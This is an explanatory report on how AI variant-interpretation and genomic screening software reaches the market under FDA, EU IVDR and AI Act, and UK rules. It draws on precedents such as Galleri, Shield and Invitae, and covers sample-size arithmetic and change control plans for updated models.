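The NHS-Galleri trial of GRAIL's test began in August 2021 and reported its full results in May 2026. The test changed during that time, and GRAIL's FDA application included an analysis to connect the different versions, according to Reuters' *Grail Submits FDA Premarket Approval Application for Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test*. Language models change even faster, so a hospital that waited five years for a trial of one would get results for a product that is no longer sold.

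Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a version of a tool may be obsolete by the end of its trial, but they still want outcome trials. They propose a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. Studies of a tool that covers many diseases could reach those numbers (the Talos programme included 4,735 people), but studies of a tool for a single rare disease could not.

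The objection about speed is strongest when a trial tests one version of a program, but many useful trials produce findings that still apply after the program changes. Krantz and colleagues found that giving doctors genome results earlier changed infants' care, and this should remain true whichever program ranks the variants. The maker of a new version would then need to show only that it finds at least as many correct diagnoses, at least as quickly. A paired study of several hundred cases could show this in months, and a laboratory could repeat a smaller study after each update.

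That shortcut depends on already knowing that the result helps patients. Nobody knew this for Galleri. Its accuracy figures and the extra early cancers suggested a benefit, but the main outcome did not confirm it. Outcome trials are therefore most necessary when a model screens healthy people or recommends treatment by itself. They are least necessary when software helps an analyst find a variant, a laboratory then confirms it, and a specialist decides what it means for the patient.

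## Passing FDA review and changing the model afterwards

The FDA does not require a trial of patients' outcomes for every device. Its requirements depend on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on the market. The program described earlier, which lists the variants that probably explain a patient's illness, is a device, so the company needs authorisation before selling it for clinical use.

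### Three routes to the market

The FDA puts devices into Class I, II or III, from lowest to highest risk. Most products that need its review take one of three routes.

| Route | Suitable for | What the maker has to show | Term for success | Standard fee, fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A device with a close predecessor | It is "substantially equivalent" to a device legally on sale, called the predicate | Clearance | $26,067 |
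| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, usually with special controls for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Grant | $173,782 |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | A Class III device | The maker's own evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Approval | $579,272 |

To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology may differ only if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A new type of device goes into Class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. The De Novo route lets the maker argue for a lower class, and a device that succeeds can then serve as a predicate for others. MammaPrint took this route in 2007. Prosigna, a rival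 test that measures 50 genes in breast tumours, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2013 with MammaPrint as its predicate.

The company's program would probably need De Novo authorization. The closest precedent may be Invitae's test for inherited cancer risk, which the FDA authorized through that route in 2023. But Invitae sequences the samples itself, and its test covers 47 genes. A program that accepts files from any laboratory and covers thousands of genes raises different questions, such as whether it works on data from other sequencing machines.

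The program's risk seems moderate as long as a specialist reviews the list and a laboratory confirms the variant. If the program gave patients a final diagnosis, or chose cancer drugs with no one checking, the FDA would be more likely to require premarket approval. The company should ask for the agency's view through a free "Pre-Submission" before it designs its main study.

### What a submission contains

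A submission starts with the intended use and a description of the device, then covers the risks, the software, cybersecurity, the laboratory and clinical studies, and the proposed label. Two FDA guidance documents from April 2018 deal specifically with genetic sequencing.

The first covers sequencing tests that help diagnose suspected inherited diseases, but not tumour sequencing or the screening of healthy people. The FDA recommends that makers define which genes and types of variant the test covers, then use samples with known sequences to measure the share of true variants the test finds, the share of unchanged positions it correctly reports as unchanged, and the share of reported variants that are real. Makers should give these results separately for each type of variant, because single-letter changes are much easier to detect than insertions and deletions. They should also repeat the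 test with different operators and instruments.

This is a problem for the company because it does not control the sequencing, or filters like the one that removed two children's variants at UPMC. It would have to state what quality of VCF file its program needs and show what happens when a file does not meet that standard.

The other 2018 document lets makers use public variant databases as evidence of clinical validity. The FDA can formally recognise a database if its curators follow written procedures, publish their reasoning, track versions and manage conflicts of interest. A maker can then cite the database's classification of a variant without submitting all the evidence behind it. In December 2018 the FDA gave its first recognition to ClinGen's expert-curated classifications.

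This saves a lot of work for a test that reports known variants. It is less useful for a predictor, whose main purpose is to score variants that experts have not yet classified. The company could still use ClinGen's classifications as the correct answers in its study, after removing any that would make it circular.

In a draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA lists what it would like to see for devices that contain AI, including where the training and test data came from, how the maker kept them separate, how the model performs in different groups of patients, how well people perform when they use it, and how the maker will monitor its performance after sale. A careful laboratory would also want to know most of this before buying the program.

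### Genomic tests that have passed

Invitae's panel is the closest precedent for variant interpretation. The company tested more than 9,000 clinical samples, and accuracy was at least 99% for every type of variant examined. This figure measures whether the test reads the DNA correctly. Invitae interprets the variants using published papers, public databases, its own records and prediction programs, under criteria based on professional guidelines. An authorised test therefore already uses prediction programs as one input among several, but this doesn't mean that the FDA has endorsed a program's score as a standalone result.

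Shield, a blood test from Guardant Health, relies more directly on an algorithm. It screens people aged 45 or older for colorectal cancer by looking for altered DNA that tumours release into the blood. The algorithm classifies each sample as "abnormal signal detected" or "normal signal detected". Its main study, ECLIPSE, enrolled 24,876 people at 265 US sites, according to the FDA. Participants also had a colonoscopy, which showed who had cancer.

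| What Shield did in ECLIPSE | Result |
|---|---|
| Found colorectal cancer | 83.1% |
| Found advanced adenomas (growths that can become cancer) | 13.2% |
| Gave a normal result to people with neither | 89.6% |

An advisory panel discussed these figures in May 2024. The panel's main worry, according to FDA's *Brief Summary of the Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel* (2024), was that a test that misses most advanced adenomas does little to prevent cancer, whereas a doctor can remove them during a colonoscopy. Panel members also warned against relying on Shield's very high negative predictive value, the share of normal results that are correct. Cancer is so rare in a screening population that even a useless test would do well on this measure. In the study's main analysis, 65 of 7,861 people had colorectal cancer, so a test that called everyone healthy would have been right 99.2% of the time.

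However, many people refuse a colonoscopy or never return a stool test, and some of them would accept a blood test. The panel voted 8–1 that Shield was safe, 6–3 that it was effective and 7–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. It also insisted that Guardant study repeated testing after approval, because nobody had data on it. The FDA approved the test on July 26, 2024 (FDA, *Shield*).

### Galleri's application

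Galleri, the multi-cancer blood test, has not completed FDA review. GRAIL has sold it since 2021 as a laboratory-developed test and has applied for premarket approval. According to CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, the application includes data from 25,490 participants in PATHFINDER 2, a US study, with a year of follow-up, and from the first screening round of the NHS-Galleri trial. Follow-up is necessary because no single examination can rule out every cancer in people who test negative, whereas a colonoscopy can nearly rule out colorectal cancer.

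FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) gives the intended use of GRAIL's test as screening "for the early detection of multiple types of cancer" in adults aged 50 or older. The September advisory panel only narrowly backed the test's effectiveness, and ABC News reports that it resisted the term "early detection" because GRAIL had not shown that the test was effective for that purpose. The FDA could therefore approve the test with a narrower claim.

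No multi-cancer screening test had FDA authorisation at the time of the vote (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*). The FDA had not announced a decision by early December 2026. GRAIL's chief executive has said he expects approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

### One claim or millions of scores

Shield and Galleri each have one main claim about a defined group of people. A single study can test such a claim because every participant receives the same kind of result. AlphaMissense's developers, by contrast, released scores for about 71 million possible missense variants. High scores in a heart gene and an epilepsy gene are different medical claims, and good evidence for one does little to support the other.

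A maker can narrow the claim in three ways. It can limit the program to genes with many known variants, which leaves out most of the rare diseases where doctors need help. It can claim only that a score provides a certain strength of evidence, as in ClinGen's calibration, and leave the classification to an expert. Or it can claim that the program puts the causal variant on a short list for a stated share of patients. This last claim is the easiest to test, because every solved case counts as one observation, whatever the gene. It also suits the company in the example, whose program ranks a patient's variants.

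### How many known variants a claim needs

Suppose that the company instead claims a sensitivity above 95% for one gene. It tests the program on *n* harmful variants, and the program finds all of them. If the true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of this happening is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times. The company can rule out any value of *s* that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely, so the lowest value it can't rule out is:

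sⁿ = 0.05, or s = 0.05^(1/n)

| Harmful variants tested, none missed | Sensitivity supported (one-sided 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | Above 60% |
| 20 | Above 86% |
| 59 | Above 95% |
| 299 | Above 99% |

A single miss raises the required numbers from 59 to 93 and from 299 to 473. Even a good program could easily fail the test. If its true sensitivity were 97%, it would find all 59 variants only 17% of the time, and at 99%, only 55% of the time. A company that wants a reasonable chance of passing therefore needs considerably more variants than the minimum.

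Most genes don't have enough classified variants to test a model. ClinGen's calibration set averaged about six per gene, including benign ones. The variants must also be new to the model and should be reasonably independent, because the company learns less from ten changes at the same position in a protein than from ten spread across it.

Pooling genes helps estimate a program's average sensitivity, but not its sensitivity in each gene. If a program found all 300 harmful variants from 50 genes with six each, its average sensitivity would be above 99% with the same confidence. But in a gene where the program misses three in ten harmful variants, it would still find all six about 12% of the time. The test would provide no direct evidence about genes it didn't include.

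Shield's main trial, ECLIPSE, enrolled almost 25,000 people, but its main sensitivity figure came from only 65 cancers. The test found 54 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 90%. The FDA accepted that uncertainty for a common cancer with established alternative tests. It could reasonably accept wide intervals for rare genes as well, if the label stated them and an expert reviewed each result.

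### Changing a model after authorisation

After authorisation, a maker may need further FDA review before replacing the model with a better one. A device with a 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. A device with premarket approval needs a supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA approved Guardant360 CDx, a blood test that guides cancer treatment, in August 2020 and approved supplement number 21 in September 2025, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). That is about one supplement every three months, although supplements also cover changes unrelated to an algorithm.

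A maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had given the agency explicit authority for them. Under guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software lists the changes, describes the methods for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use.

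For the company's program, a plan might look like this:

| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain each year on newly classified missense variants | Yes, with fixed limits on how far performance may fall |
| Accept VCF files from another sequencing machine | Probably, if the plan names the machine type and the tests |
| Add non-coding variants | Doubtful, because the evidence and the likely errors are so different |
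| Give results directly to families | No, because the intended users change |
| Issue a final classification without review | No, because the program's role changes |

The testing part of such a plan is difficult because a company that checks every new version on the same variants, and keeps changing the model until it passes, gradually fits the model to the test. To avoid this, the company needs to hold back some variants for each update, and in genes with few known variants it will soon run out. Guardant, which developed Shield, has an easier task because it can compare versions in a large group of people with known colonoscopy results. It tested a newer algorithm in an expanded group from ECLIPSE and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%, almost the same as before, according to OncLive.

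The most awkward changes come from suppliers. For example, the company might add another firm's language model to read papers about each variant. If the supplier updates that model, the company's authorised product changes without any action by the company, which is still responsible for the finished product. The company can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates in the contract, and run a set of solved cases every day to detect unannounced changes.

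A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can help only in part, because the company can't describe improvements that the supplier has not yet planned. The plan could instead set out the tests that any new version must pass before the company adopts it, but it is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended plan. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the company may have to switch off the feature that relies on the model.

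### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. According to the agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper proposes no policy changes and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. A company that designed its study around the paper alone would therefore be taking a risk.

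The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. One is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence, which would look something like this in genetics:

| Level | Possible genetic example |
|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Summarises papers about an *ATP1A3* variant for a laboratory director |
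| Directs an action | Tells a neurologist to stop a child's epilepsy drug because of a variant |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Orders tests for the parents once a geneticist agrees |
| Acts autonomously | Classifies the variant and sends the family the result |

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's concern that a chatbot may move between these levels, starting with general information and becoming more directive as the conversation goes on. The FDA also asks whether software for patients or generalists is riskier than software for specialists, because patients and generalists may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. For example, a paediatrician reading about *ATP1A3* for the first time might miss an error.

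To evaluate such devices before sale, the agency is considering "competency" testing, loosely modelled on how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors. It would begin with benchmarks of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance on unfamiliar cases. Software agents would also have to show that they can plan and complete a series of steps safely. The maker would then need clinical confirmation, which could mean:

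- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", another name for silent running
- conversations with people playing patients
- review of its answers by clinicians
- a prospective study, though not in every case.

Confirmation matters in genetics because a language model can state the rules correctly and still misapply them, as the Baylor models did when counting patients. A benchmark of exam questions could easily miss such errors.

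The FDA also asks about voluntary "foundation model master files". A language model supplier could use one to give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. This would help a small genomics company that can't see the supplier's training data. But a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. Suppliers might also decline to take part.

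Finally, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians check samples of the output and watch for declining performance. This is sensible for errors that are found quickly, but in genetics it can take years to learn that a classification was wrong, and by then relatives may have had surgery or stopped their check-ups. Monitoring could detect when a program starts to miscount the patients described in papers, since an expert can recount them the same day, but it would be a poor substitute for testing beforehand how well a model predicts the effects of rare variants.

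### Responses to the paper

The FDA posed 26 questions and accepted comments until October 19, 2026. Lawyers and regulatory specialists who published assessments during that period disagree about how new the ideas are. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the paper was an "open acknowledgement that this is a totally different beast". Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, and that the new names may confuse people. Lenz's view seems more accurate for a variant program, because the proposed methods closely resemble the retrospective tests and silent running that laboratories already use.

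Lenz mainly criticizes the agency for discussing how to test these devices without first discussing how a maker should specify what the device has to do. If a device's answers vary from run to run, the maker needs to decide in advance how much variation is acceptable. For example, the maker of a gene-ranking program might limit how often the causal gene may drop out of the top ten when a laboratory repeats the same case.

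Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to Classes I, II and III. The firm sees no sign that the FDA intends to set a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

Opinions also differ on monitoring. Arnold & Porter say the FDA appears willing to balance evidence from before and after sale. Lenz is sceptical, because earlier guidance already allowed this and the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. The question may take a while to settle. Covington points out that key FDA guidance on AI devices came years after the agency's 2019 discussion paper and 2021 action plan.

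### Pilots that allow use before full review

Two recent pilots let patients use AI products while evidence about them is still being collected. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which is linked to a Medicare programme that pays for improvements in chronic disease. The FDA planned to choose up to ten makers in each of four areas. It would not enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while the makers collected and reported data on real patients.

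The areas are early heart, kidney and metabolic disease, more advanced forms of the same conditions, muscle and bone problems, and behavioural health. None of them covers genetic diagnosis. The design would also be hard to apply to genetic diagnosis, because a blood pressure program can show results in months, whereas a program for rare variants may have only a few patients with the same disease.

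In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot doesn't cover genomics either, and a state can relax its own rules on medical practice but not federal device law.

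A genetics laboratory could still borrow the idea of loosening supervision in stages. By the same calculation as before, 100 cases without an error would support an error rate below 3%, and 500 would support one below 0.6%. But those figures hold only if the reviewer can recognise an error. A physician can usually tell whether an acne treatment is suitable for a patient, but a geneticist reviewing the classification of a variant seen in only one family may have no better evidence than the program used.

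## Gaining approval in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the company with the variant-ranking program would have a notified body check its evidence that the program meets the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), because no EU agency authorises diagnostic software. A notified body is an independent testing organisation that a national authority designates and the manufacturer pays. If the notified body issues a certificate, the company can put a CE mark on the program and sell it in every EU country.

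### Is the program a diagnostic, and in which class?

The IVDR covers software that its maker intends for examining human specimens to provide information about, for example, a disease, an inherited predisposition or a likely response to treatment. EU guidance also includes software that analyses data from diagnostic tests for the benefit of individual patients, even if it does not examine the specimens directly. Software that only stores or transmits data, or performs a simple search, is not a device.

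The company's program also uses the patient's symptoms, so under the guidance, which regulation applies depends on which data mainly determine the result. The program would have nothing to rank without the sequence data, so it comes under the IVDR. Face2Gene, which works from photographs, would come under the parallel Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support software that a professional can review. Software that reads the boy's signed report and recommends follow-up to his neurologist might be exempt from device rules in the United States, but would probably count as a device in the EU.

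The IVDR has four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D, and puts human genetic testing in class C. A wrong genetic result can seriously harm the person tested, but it doesn't endanger the public the way a missed infection in donated blood can. Exceptions include sequencing machines, which are in class A, and genetic tests for rhesus blood group, which are in class D if doctors use them to match transfusions. Having a geneticist review every result would not move the company's program down to class B, although it could help the program avoid the FDA's highest class.

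Under the EU's previous rules, makers of most genetic tests could declare their own products compliant. Class C products that entered the market that way can stay until December 31, 2028, if their design has not changed significantly and the maker applied to a notified body by May 26, 2026. This grace period does not apply to new programs.

### What the notified body checks

The notified body audits the company's quality system, which covers how the company develops software, controls suppliers and handles complaints. It also reviews technical files on the program's purpose, risks, cybersecurity and performance. If a company sells many similar class C products, the notified body can examine one representative product from each group. It audits the company again at least once a year, and certificates last up to five years.

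The performance evaluation has three parts.

| Part | What the maker has to show | For the company's program |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific validity | What the test detects is linked to the condition | Harmful *ATP1A3* variants cause alternating hemiplegia, and the other genes covered have similar evidence |
| Analytical performance | The product gives correct and repeatable results | The same VCF file always produces the same list, and the program handles each type of variant it claims to cover |
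| Clinical performance | Results correspond to patients' actual conditions | The causal variant is on the short list in a stated share of solved cases |

Demonstrating scientific validity takes a lot of work for a program that covers thousands of genes. The company could cite expert-curated databases of gene–disease links, but it would have to keep the list current as researchers discover new diseases. It could also limit its claim to genes with strong evidence and add others later.

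The IVDR requires a clinical performance study unless the maker can justify relying on published papers or experience from routine testing. Stored data from solved cases would suit this program, as long as those cases were not used to develop the model. The maker has to update its evaluation at least once a year and publish a summary of the product's safety and performance.

None of the three parts requires a trial that measures patients' health. According to the regulation's preamble, the benefit of a diagnostic is accurate information, while the patient's final outcome depends on the treatments available. A program could therefore pass without evidence that it leads to more diagnoses than a laboratory's existing methods.

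### Tests that a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the IVDR exempts tests that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, including review by a notified body. This is the closest European equivalent to the US laboratory-developed test, but it has more conditions. The institution must:

- meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements
- keep the test within its own legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale
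- work under a quality system and comply with the laboratory standard ISO 15189 or national rules
- publish a declaration about the test, and give the authorities its reasons for making it if they ask
- review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

A hospital could build a published predictor into its exome test under this exemption, and would generally have to treat a "research use only" program the same way. It could analyse samples from other hospitals but could not give them the pipeline. This seriously restricts small hospitals, which might otherwise share one well-tested program.

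From December 31, 2030, the institution will also have to justify why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. Suppose a hospital has used its own pipeline for years when the company's program receives a CE mark. The hospital would need evidence that its pipeline does something the program doesn't, such as detecting variants in a gene that the program handles badly. The most convincing evidence would come from running both on the same solved cases. This comparison would be useful to patients, but a laboratory with many in-house tests could spend much of its time on such justifications.

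### When the AI Act applies too

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical or diagnostic product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Class C products need this assessment, so the company's program would be high-risk. A hospital's in-house test does not go to a notified body, so it seems to fall outside this category.

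A 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. This could help the maker of a sequencing machine that uses AI to schedule its runs, but not the variant company, whose AI is the product itself.

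High-risk systems must also be trained and tested on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the maker must look for biases. For a variant predictor, this would mean checking how many of its known harmful variants come from each ancestry group, and how many labels depended on earlier predictors. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes clear that companies may exceptionally use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

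The company also has to document how it designed and trained the model, and build in automatic logging. It can combine this documentation with its IVDR file. If it relies on another firm's language model, the two firms must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This puts the company in a better position than the FDA's proposed master files would, because a supplier could decline to create one.

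Laboratories that use the program must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The maker needs a plan for collecting performance data after sale. If the system continues to learn in use, the maker must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. This risk is particularly high for variant predictors because some of ClinVar's labels already depend on their scores.

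### Dates in force, and proposals to change them

The high-risk duties for medical products were due to apply from August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The amendment postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament adopted it in June 2026, and it took effect on July 27.

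| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law gives equal protection |
| January 27, 2028 | Notified bodies for devices lose a temporary power to assess high-risk AI without separate designation under the AI Act |
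| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical and diagnostic products |
| December 31, 2028 | Older class C diagnostics need an IVDR certificate |
| December 31, 2030 | Hospitals must justify in-house tests against products on the market |

The temporary power ends about six months before the high-risk duties begin. The company should therefore ask whether its notified body is seeking designation under the AI Act. If it isn't, the company may have to find another one.

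Products already on sale when the AI Act's high-risk requirements take effect don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. This spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to keep an outdated predictor. For example, a company that replaced its model in 2029 with one that missed fewer harmful variants might face a full AI Act assessment, while a competitor that changed nothing would not.

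Most of the AI Act could still stop applying directly to medical products. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed simplifying the MDR and IVDR and changing the AI Act's list of product laws. Devices would move from Section A of that list to Section B (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B only when lawmakers write corresponding rules into the product's own legislation. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

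The proposal would also remove the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would set timelines for notified bodies' assessments and give the European Medicines Agency a larger role in coordination and advice, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*.

None of this is law yet. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). EU governments adopted their own position on December 8, according to *Medizinprodukte* by TÜV-Verband, the German testing association. Parliament and the governments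 still have to agree on a final text, and adoption is expected in the second quarter of 2027, according to a British government memorandum, *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. Until then, the company should plan for August 2, 2028.

### The British route

In Great Britain, the company could reach the market with much less outside review. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow the EU's older rules for diagnostics, which require independent assessment mainly for a short list of tests, such as those for HIV and major blood groups. Variant-interpretation software is generally not on the list, so the company can declare that its program complies and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency can investigate later, and since June 2025 makers have had stricter duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

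This is light oversight for a program that could lead a surgeon to remove healthy tissue. The MHRA plans to replace the old list with risk classes closer to the EU's. Meanwhile, Great Britain also accepts products with a CE mark. For diagnostics, rules made in 2023 allow this until June 30, 2030, and the MHRA has said it would consult on accepting them indefinitely.

Northern Ireland follows EU device law under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit arrangement with the EU. A company that wants to sell throughout the UK therefore has to meet the IVDR, and the EU's reform will apply in Northern Ireland too.

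The MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to study regulatory problems that AI products raise. Companies work through these problems with the regulator, the NHS and the bodies that assess devices, using simulated or closely supervised tests. The first group included Philips software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and a later group included software that writes notes from consultations. A company whose software interprets genetic variants could learn from how these projects test for invented statements, but taking part in the Airlock does not authorise a product.

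### Getting into an NHS laboratory

A CE mark or MHRA registration allows a company to sell its program, but the NHS decides separately whether to use it. In England, the National Genomic Test Directory lists which genetic tests the health service pays for, which patients can have them and which method laboratories should use. It might specify whole genome sequencing for one group of patients and a gene panel for another, but it doesn't approve individual prediction programs.

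For whole genomes, the government-owned company Genomics England runs a central analysis that includes Exomiser. The company sends the prioritised variants to regional NHS laboratories, where scientists classify them using guidelines from the Association for Clinical Genomic Science. For other tests, the laboratories have more choice of software. They must validate it to keep their accreditation, and the NHS also checks digital products for clinical safety, data protection and security.

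A company might therefore have to convince Genomics England for one kind of test and several regional laboratories for another. Participants in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Policy workshop on genomics and artificial intelligence*, held in Dublin in November 2024, wanted independent evaluations that use standard datasets and cover diverse populations. Such evaluations would save each laboratory from repeating the same basic comparison. Participants also worried that commercial pressure could lead health services to buy expensive products of little clinical use or to depend on one supplier.

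### Products that have passed

VarSome's class C platform, which classifies variants for an expert to check, is the closest European precedent for the company's program. Its certificate shows that a notified body can certify a broad variant-interpretation tool, but not that every automatic classification is correct or that laboratories can report these classifications without review.

Prof. Valmed, a German product built on a language model, received class IIb certification under the MDR in 2025. It answers health professionals' questions using checked medical sources and is meant to support decisions on diagnosis and treatment. Because it is a general clinical tool, its certificate is only a rough precedent for a language model that counts patients in papers or assigns ACMG/AMP evidence codes.

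### Compared with the United States

| Question | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the company's program? | The FDA | A notified body | Usually the company itself, with the MHRA able to investigate |
| What may a laboratory do on its own? | Build and validate its own test under CLIA | Make and use a test within one institution, under the conditions of Article 5(5) | Make and use a test within one institution, largely outside device rules |
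| What happens when the model changes? | A new submission if the change is significant, unless an authorised change plan covers it | The notified body reviews significant changes | The company updates its own evidence and declaration |

The FDA, a public agency, publishes summaries of many of its decisions, so a company can study why an earlier test passed. A notified body depends on fees from the companies it assesses, which could tempt it to be lenient, although national authorities supervise it. The EU system has the advantage that genetic software has a settled class, while in the United States the same company would have to argue for a moderate risk classification through the De Novo route.

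Laboratories are freer in the United States, at least since the Texas ruling, because they don't have to justify keeping their own test when a similar commercial product appears. The European condition gives companies a stronger incentive to pay for certification, because a certified product could displace in-house tests. The condition could also leave patients worse off if a hospital gives up a good test because it lacks the staff to justify keeping it.

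The AI Act has a provision for updates similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that its maker described in advance and that were part of the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications under the AI Act. The notified body may still have to approve the same changes under the IVDR, so a company should agree with that body early on which updates the body wants to see. The MHRA has published principles for change plans jointly with the FDA and Canada's regulator, but these are guidance, not a formal approval route.

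### Is the burden too heavy?

The trade association MedTech Europe broadly supports the proposed changes to the IVDR and wants some to go further, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) presents the reform as a response to uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices. The EESC, an EU advisory committee that represents employers, workers and civil society, also welcomes the reform, but its *Proposal for a Regulation* asks for predictable results from different notified bodies so that inconsistent decisions don't burden small firms.

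The TÜV-Verband replies that the governments' position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It wants inspections and costs reduced only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from inspections, so they have a financial interest in this argument. The concern about AI is still reasonable, because the IVDR has detailed rules on performance but much less detailed rules on how manufacturers should choose and check training data. If medical products move to Section B before equivalent data rules are in place, a biased variant predictor could be harder to catch.

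Hospital laboratories object to the conditions on in-house tests. The BioMed Alliance, which represents European medical societies, has argued that these conditions take up scarce staff time and could threaten tests for rare diseases. US laboratories made much the same argument against FDA review.

Patients have reason to want both faster access, because delays in reviewing a useful program can prolong a family's wait for a diagnosis, and careful checks, because a wrong diagnosis may lead a family to make irreversible decisions. Participants in the Dublin workshop concluded that patients and the public should help to design the rules as well as the products and services. For variant software, they could be asked how many missed diagnoses they would accept to avoid one false diagnosis. Otherwise, the company makes that choice when it sets the program's threshold.
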